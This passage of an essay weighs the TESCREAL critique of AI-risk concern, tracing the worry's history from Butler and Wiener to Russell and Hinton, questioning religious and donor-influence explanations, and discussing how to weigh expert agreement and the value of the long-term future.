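Other transhumanists answered Gebru and Torres from the left. James Hughes, a sociologist who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, then an early-career scientist, published "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" in 2023. They shared some of the criticisms, especially of Silicon Valley's rich, but argued that each of these philosophies has a progressive wing that the critics ignore. They also argued that condemning the philosophies wholesale discourages people from thinking about new technology when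 they most need to. They made the case again in 2025 on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times*.

Hughes and Sennesh are right about the progressive wing, and Hughes is a good example of it. Their charge of conspiracy theory is weaker, because the overlaps are a matter of public record and friends can found several organisations without conspiring. The charge fits looser versions of the thesis better, such as the Washington Spectator's *Understanding TESCREAL*, which places pick-up artists "near-adjacent" to the TESCREAL milieu because both attract contrarian young men.

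### Where else the worry came from

People outside the transhumanist movement also came up with the worry about AI, which suggests that it doesn't depend on transhumanism. Luke Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, begins in 1863, 125 years before the first issue of *Extropy*. That year the English writer Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to hold "the real supremacy over the world" and proposed, with at least some irony, that people destroy every one of them. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), robots exterminate almost the entire human race. In 1966 a writer named Cade argued that rival nations would have to hand their decisions to thinking machines or be ruled by nations that had. The timeline also includes Alan Turing and I. J. Good.

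The timeline should also include Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. In 1960 he warned that if we use a machine whose operation we can't interrupt, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. His argument, like Turing's and Good's, doesn't depend on the premise that death is bad.

Muehlhauser was running the Singularity Institute when he compiled the timeline, so he had an interest in showing that the idea had a long history. One reader accused him of leaving out the sceptics. Muehlhauser asked for examples of anyone who had criticised the idea before 1993, and the reader answered that nobody bothers to criticise an idea until it becomes popular.

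The timeline also supports Gebru and Torres up to a point. According to it, hundreds of discussions on the Extropians list produced important new ideas, which Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel later developed in public. In 1970 Good proposed an association to study the danger, hoping that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. The nearest thing to it was the Singularity Institute, thirty years later. The Extropians and their friends did most of the early organising, though the arguments came from many places.

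More recently, some researchers have come to worry about AI risk through their own research in the field. Stuart Russell co-wrote the standard AI textbook and asked in its first edition, in 1995, what would happen if the field succeeded. He later built a research programme around the problem Wiener had described. His concern isn't completely independent of the early AI-risk community, because the textbook's third edition cites Yudkowsky.

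Geoffrey Hinton is a better example. He helped develop the methods behind today's models, and for most of his career he thought machines as intelligent as people were a long way off. He left Google in 2023 after concluding that digital intelligence might be better than ours, because thousands of copies of a model can share whatever one of them learns. He is not an anti-deathist either. In a talk that year, he said researchers had found out how to make immortal beings, though not human ones, and that immortality for old white men would be a very bad idea.

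Hinton and Russell may be wrong, but transhumanism can't explain why they are worried. It can't explain who is unworried either, since Yudkowsky, who wants a ban on superintelligence, came from the same circles as Goertzel and Ray Kurzweil, who want to build it. Torres, who left those circles, supports a moratorium on AI research, possibly a permanent one, according to Brennan. People with this shared background have reached all of these positions, so the background doesn't help in choosing between them.

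### Is it a religion?

In the Truthdig essay, Torres describes transhumanism as a "new, secular religion" that atheists invented because they missed the hope and purpose of traditional religion. In Torres's account, it promises eternal life, Alcor offers resurrection to those who die too soon, and AGI is the God that engineers will build, or a demon if they build it badly. In *Why Silicon Valley’s Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You*, Bucar (2026) similarly calls tech leaders' beliefs about the future an eschatology, a doctrine of last things, and argues that it shapes how they develop AI. In *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, Farrell (2026) describes Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* as beginning with Yudkowsky's hopes of perfect health and immortality.

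Some believers have noticed the likeness to religion. Goertzel wrote in his *Cosmist Manifesto* that future science would achieve "most of the promises of religions". Kevin Kelly of *Wired*, who discussed singularities and raptures with Gilman, refuses to believe in either the heaven or the hell.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion who studied these communities at length, compared the writings of Hans Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). In both he found people who feel out of place in a divided world and expect a transcendent new one, where they will live in purified bodies, a hope that describes uploading quite well.

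The anthropologist Abou Farman, who did fieldwork among cryonicists and other immortalists for *On Not Dying* (2020), argues instead that secular thought produced immortalism by itself. Secular culture teaches that there is no soul, no afterlife and no purpose in the cosmos, but also that each life has meaning and that medicine should prolong it. Farman argues that immortalism grows out of this tension, and that calling it leftover Christianity misses what is new about it.

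In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, a 2021 chapter, the political theorist Apolline Taillandier uses transhumanists' own texts to trace their movement from the Extropians' libertarian optimism to a later preoccupation with catastrophe. She reads transhumanism as political thought with more than one story about the future, which makes it hard to treat as one creed.

A resemblance to religion would count against the case for AI risk if people held the belief regardless of the evidence. The record on this is mixed. Kurzweil has kept his optimism through several missed predictions. But Yudkowsky gave up his proof that any superintelligence would be good, even though he was counting on one to end death. Wishful thinking should have led him to keep the view he held in 1996. Most LessWrong readers who have signed up for cryonics expect it to fail, while members of a church don't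 usually expect that of the resurrection.

The religious comparison also fits the hope of a good outcome better than the fear of a bad one. In the biblical apocalypses God wins, so the faithful are sure of a good ending, whereas Yudkowsky thinks nothing guarantees one. Brennan has a simpler reply to Torres: atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and there is nothing sinister about it.

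A belief can be religious in origin and still be true. Johannes Kepler searched for order in the heavens because he thought God had put it there, and he was right that the planets move in ellipses. Philosophers call rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* looks for religious origins in the critics' own view, and traces their talk of millenarianism to twentieth-century Christian arguments about whether history is bound to end in a golden age. If theological origins were enough to refute a view, they would refute the critics' view too.

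Some critics avoid the problem by criticizing the argument itself. Ethics Unwrapped's *If Someone Builds It, Will We All Die?* objects that too many contingencies stand between Yudkowsky and Soares's premises and their conclusion. That objection doesn't depend on where their hopes came from.

### Did the donors' fear of death set the agenda?

Torres writes about several rich men who don't want to die. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, put $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which is trying to rejuvenate old bodies. He also signed up with Nectome, a start-up that plans to preserve people's brains for uploading, using a procedure that would kill the customer. Thiel told the *Times* that he wants people to be able to "change your whole body". These examples don't show that men like these chose the questions that AI-risk researchers worked on.

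To count this history against the case for AI risk, a critic would have to show that the donors paid for AI-risk work in order to live longer, and that the work would have been different without them. Altman's case shows neither, because the Singularity Institute was fifteen years old when he helped found OpenAI.

Thiel is a better candidate, since the institute once depended heavily on his money. But he explained those gifts as cheap leverage, and the known terms of his matching offers concerned how much other donors gave, not what the staff studied. He also wanted the institute to build AI, and its agenda moved away from that, which presumably would not have happened if he had been steering it.

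Donors can still shape a field without giving orders, because they help decide which small groups survive. The institute focused mainly on a single very powerful machine and its goals. If Thiel had instead funded a group that worried about surveillance or automated weapons, "AI safety" might now mean something different. This is plausible but hard to test, and it applies best to the years before Open Philanthropy became the largest named donor.

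The charge is more convincing when Torres applies it to the companies. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres says that every major company in the race for superintelligence came directly out of the TESCREAL movement, that their founders wanted a techno-utopia, and that profit became a significant motive only after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. DeepMind's history partly supports this, since Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were both early investors. But wanting a utopia is a much broader motive than wanting not to die. Thiel also funded both a company building AGI and a charity concerned about its dangers, which makes it harder to say how his fear of death influenced what he funded.

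Torres's account conflicts with another popular suspicion, that the industry made up the danger for its own purposes. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls the danger a story that the AI industry has imposed. Wallens (2026) argues in *Red Lines* that tech industrialists' warnings of a rogue AI conceal reactionary aims. Some executives may well find the warnings useful, but Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, when nobody had a superintelligence business to promote. On this point, the history counts in favour of the people who are worried.

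### What a sceptic can use it for

The history does affect how much weight to give people's opinions. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is as dangerous as Yudkowsky believes, and then hears a well-informed stranger agree with him. If such a person would say so 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 30 per cent of the time when it is false, the reader's estimate should rise to

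(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25%.

The reader then learns that the stranger has spent ten years among friends who all believe the claim, and would have made it 90 per cent of the time whether or not it was true. The reader's estimate goes back to 10 per cent but doesn't fall any further, because an uninformative opinion isn't evidence for the opposite view.

These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to a real list of signatures. Twenty signatures from one social circle should count for much less than twenty from people who have never met, and Hinton's should count as largely independent evidence. Agreement among critics should be weighed the same way. Torres (2026), in *Humor and Dread*, announces plans to found an anti-TESCREAL institute with about fifteen academics and activists, who may soon form a social circle too.

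The history also helps reveal assumptions that people in these circles seldom defend because they share them so completely. The most important is that a very large future has enormous value. Torres quotes Yudkowsky's answer when asked how many people may die to prevent AGI. He said there should be enough survivors to form "a viable reproductive population", because there would then still be a chance of reaching the stars. Someone who judged the matter by the people now alive would probably not have answered that way.

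In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes three positions on why extinction would matter. Some people think it would be bad only because of how the last generation would die, others also count the loss of everyone who might have lived later, and a few think the world would be better off without us. Bostrom's astronomical estimates of how many people could live in the future matter only to those who hold the second position.

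Most people don't seem to start from the view that extinction is uniquely bad. In 2019 the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everybody. Derek Parfit had argued that the difference between the second and third is much greater than the difference between the first and second, because only extinction destroys the future. Fewer than a quarter of those asked the plain question agreed. About three quarters agreed when told that humanity would otherwise go on to a future better than today in every way. So the disagreement may be partly about how good the future will be, and transhumanists have always been unusually confident that it will be good.

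How much the assumption matters depends on the size of the risk. In 2013 Bostrom considered cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point. If the future holds 10¹⁶ lives, his cautious estimate, this is worth

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives.

If only the 8.3 billion people now alive count, reducing the risk of extinction by one in 100 million is worth 83 lives. A charity choosing between malaria nets and such a tiny reduction therefore has to decide whether to count a large future population. Brennan replies that hardly anyone has reorganised their life around odds this small, and that people who worry about AI generally expect it soon and think the danger is substantial. If the risk is 10 per cent, as Hubinger estimates, the expected loss is 830 million of the people now alive, about ten times as many as died in the Second World War.
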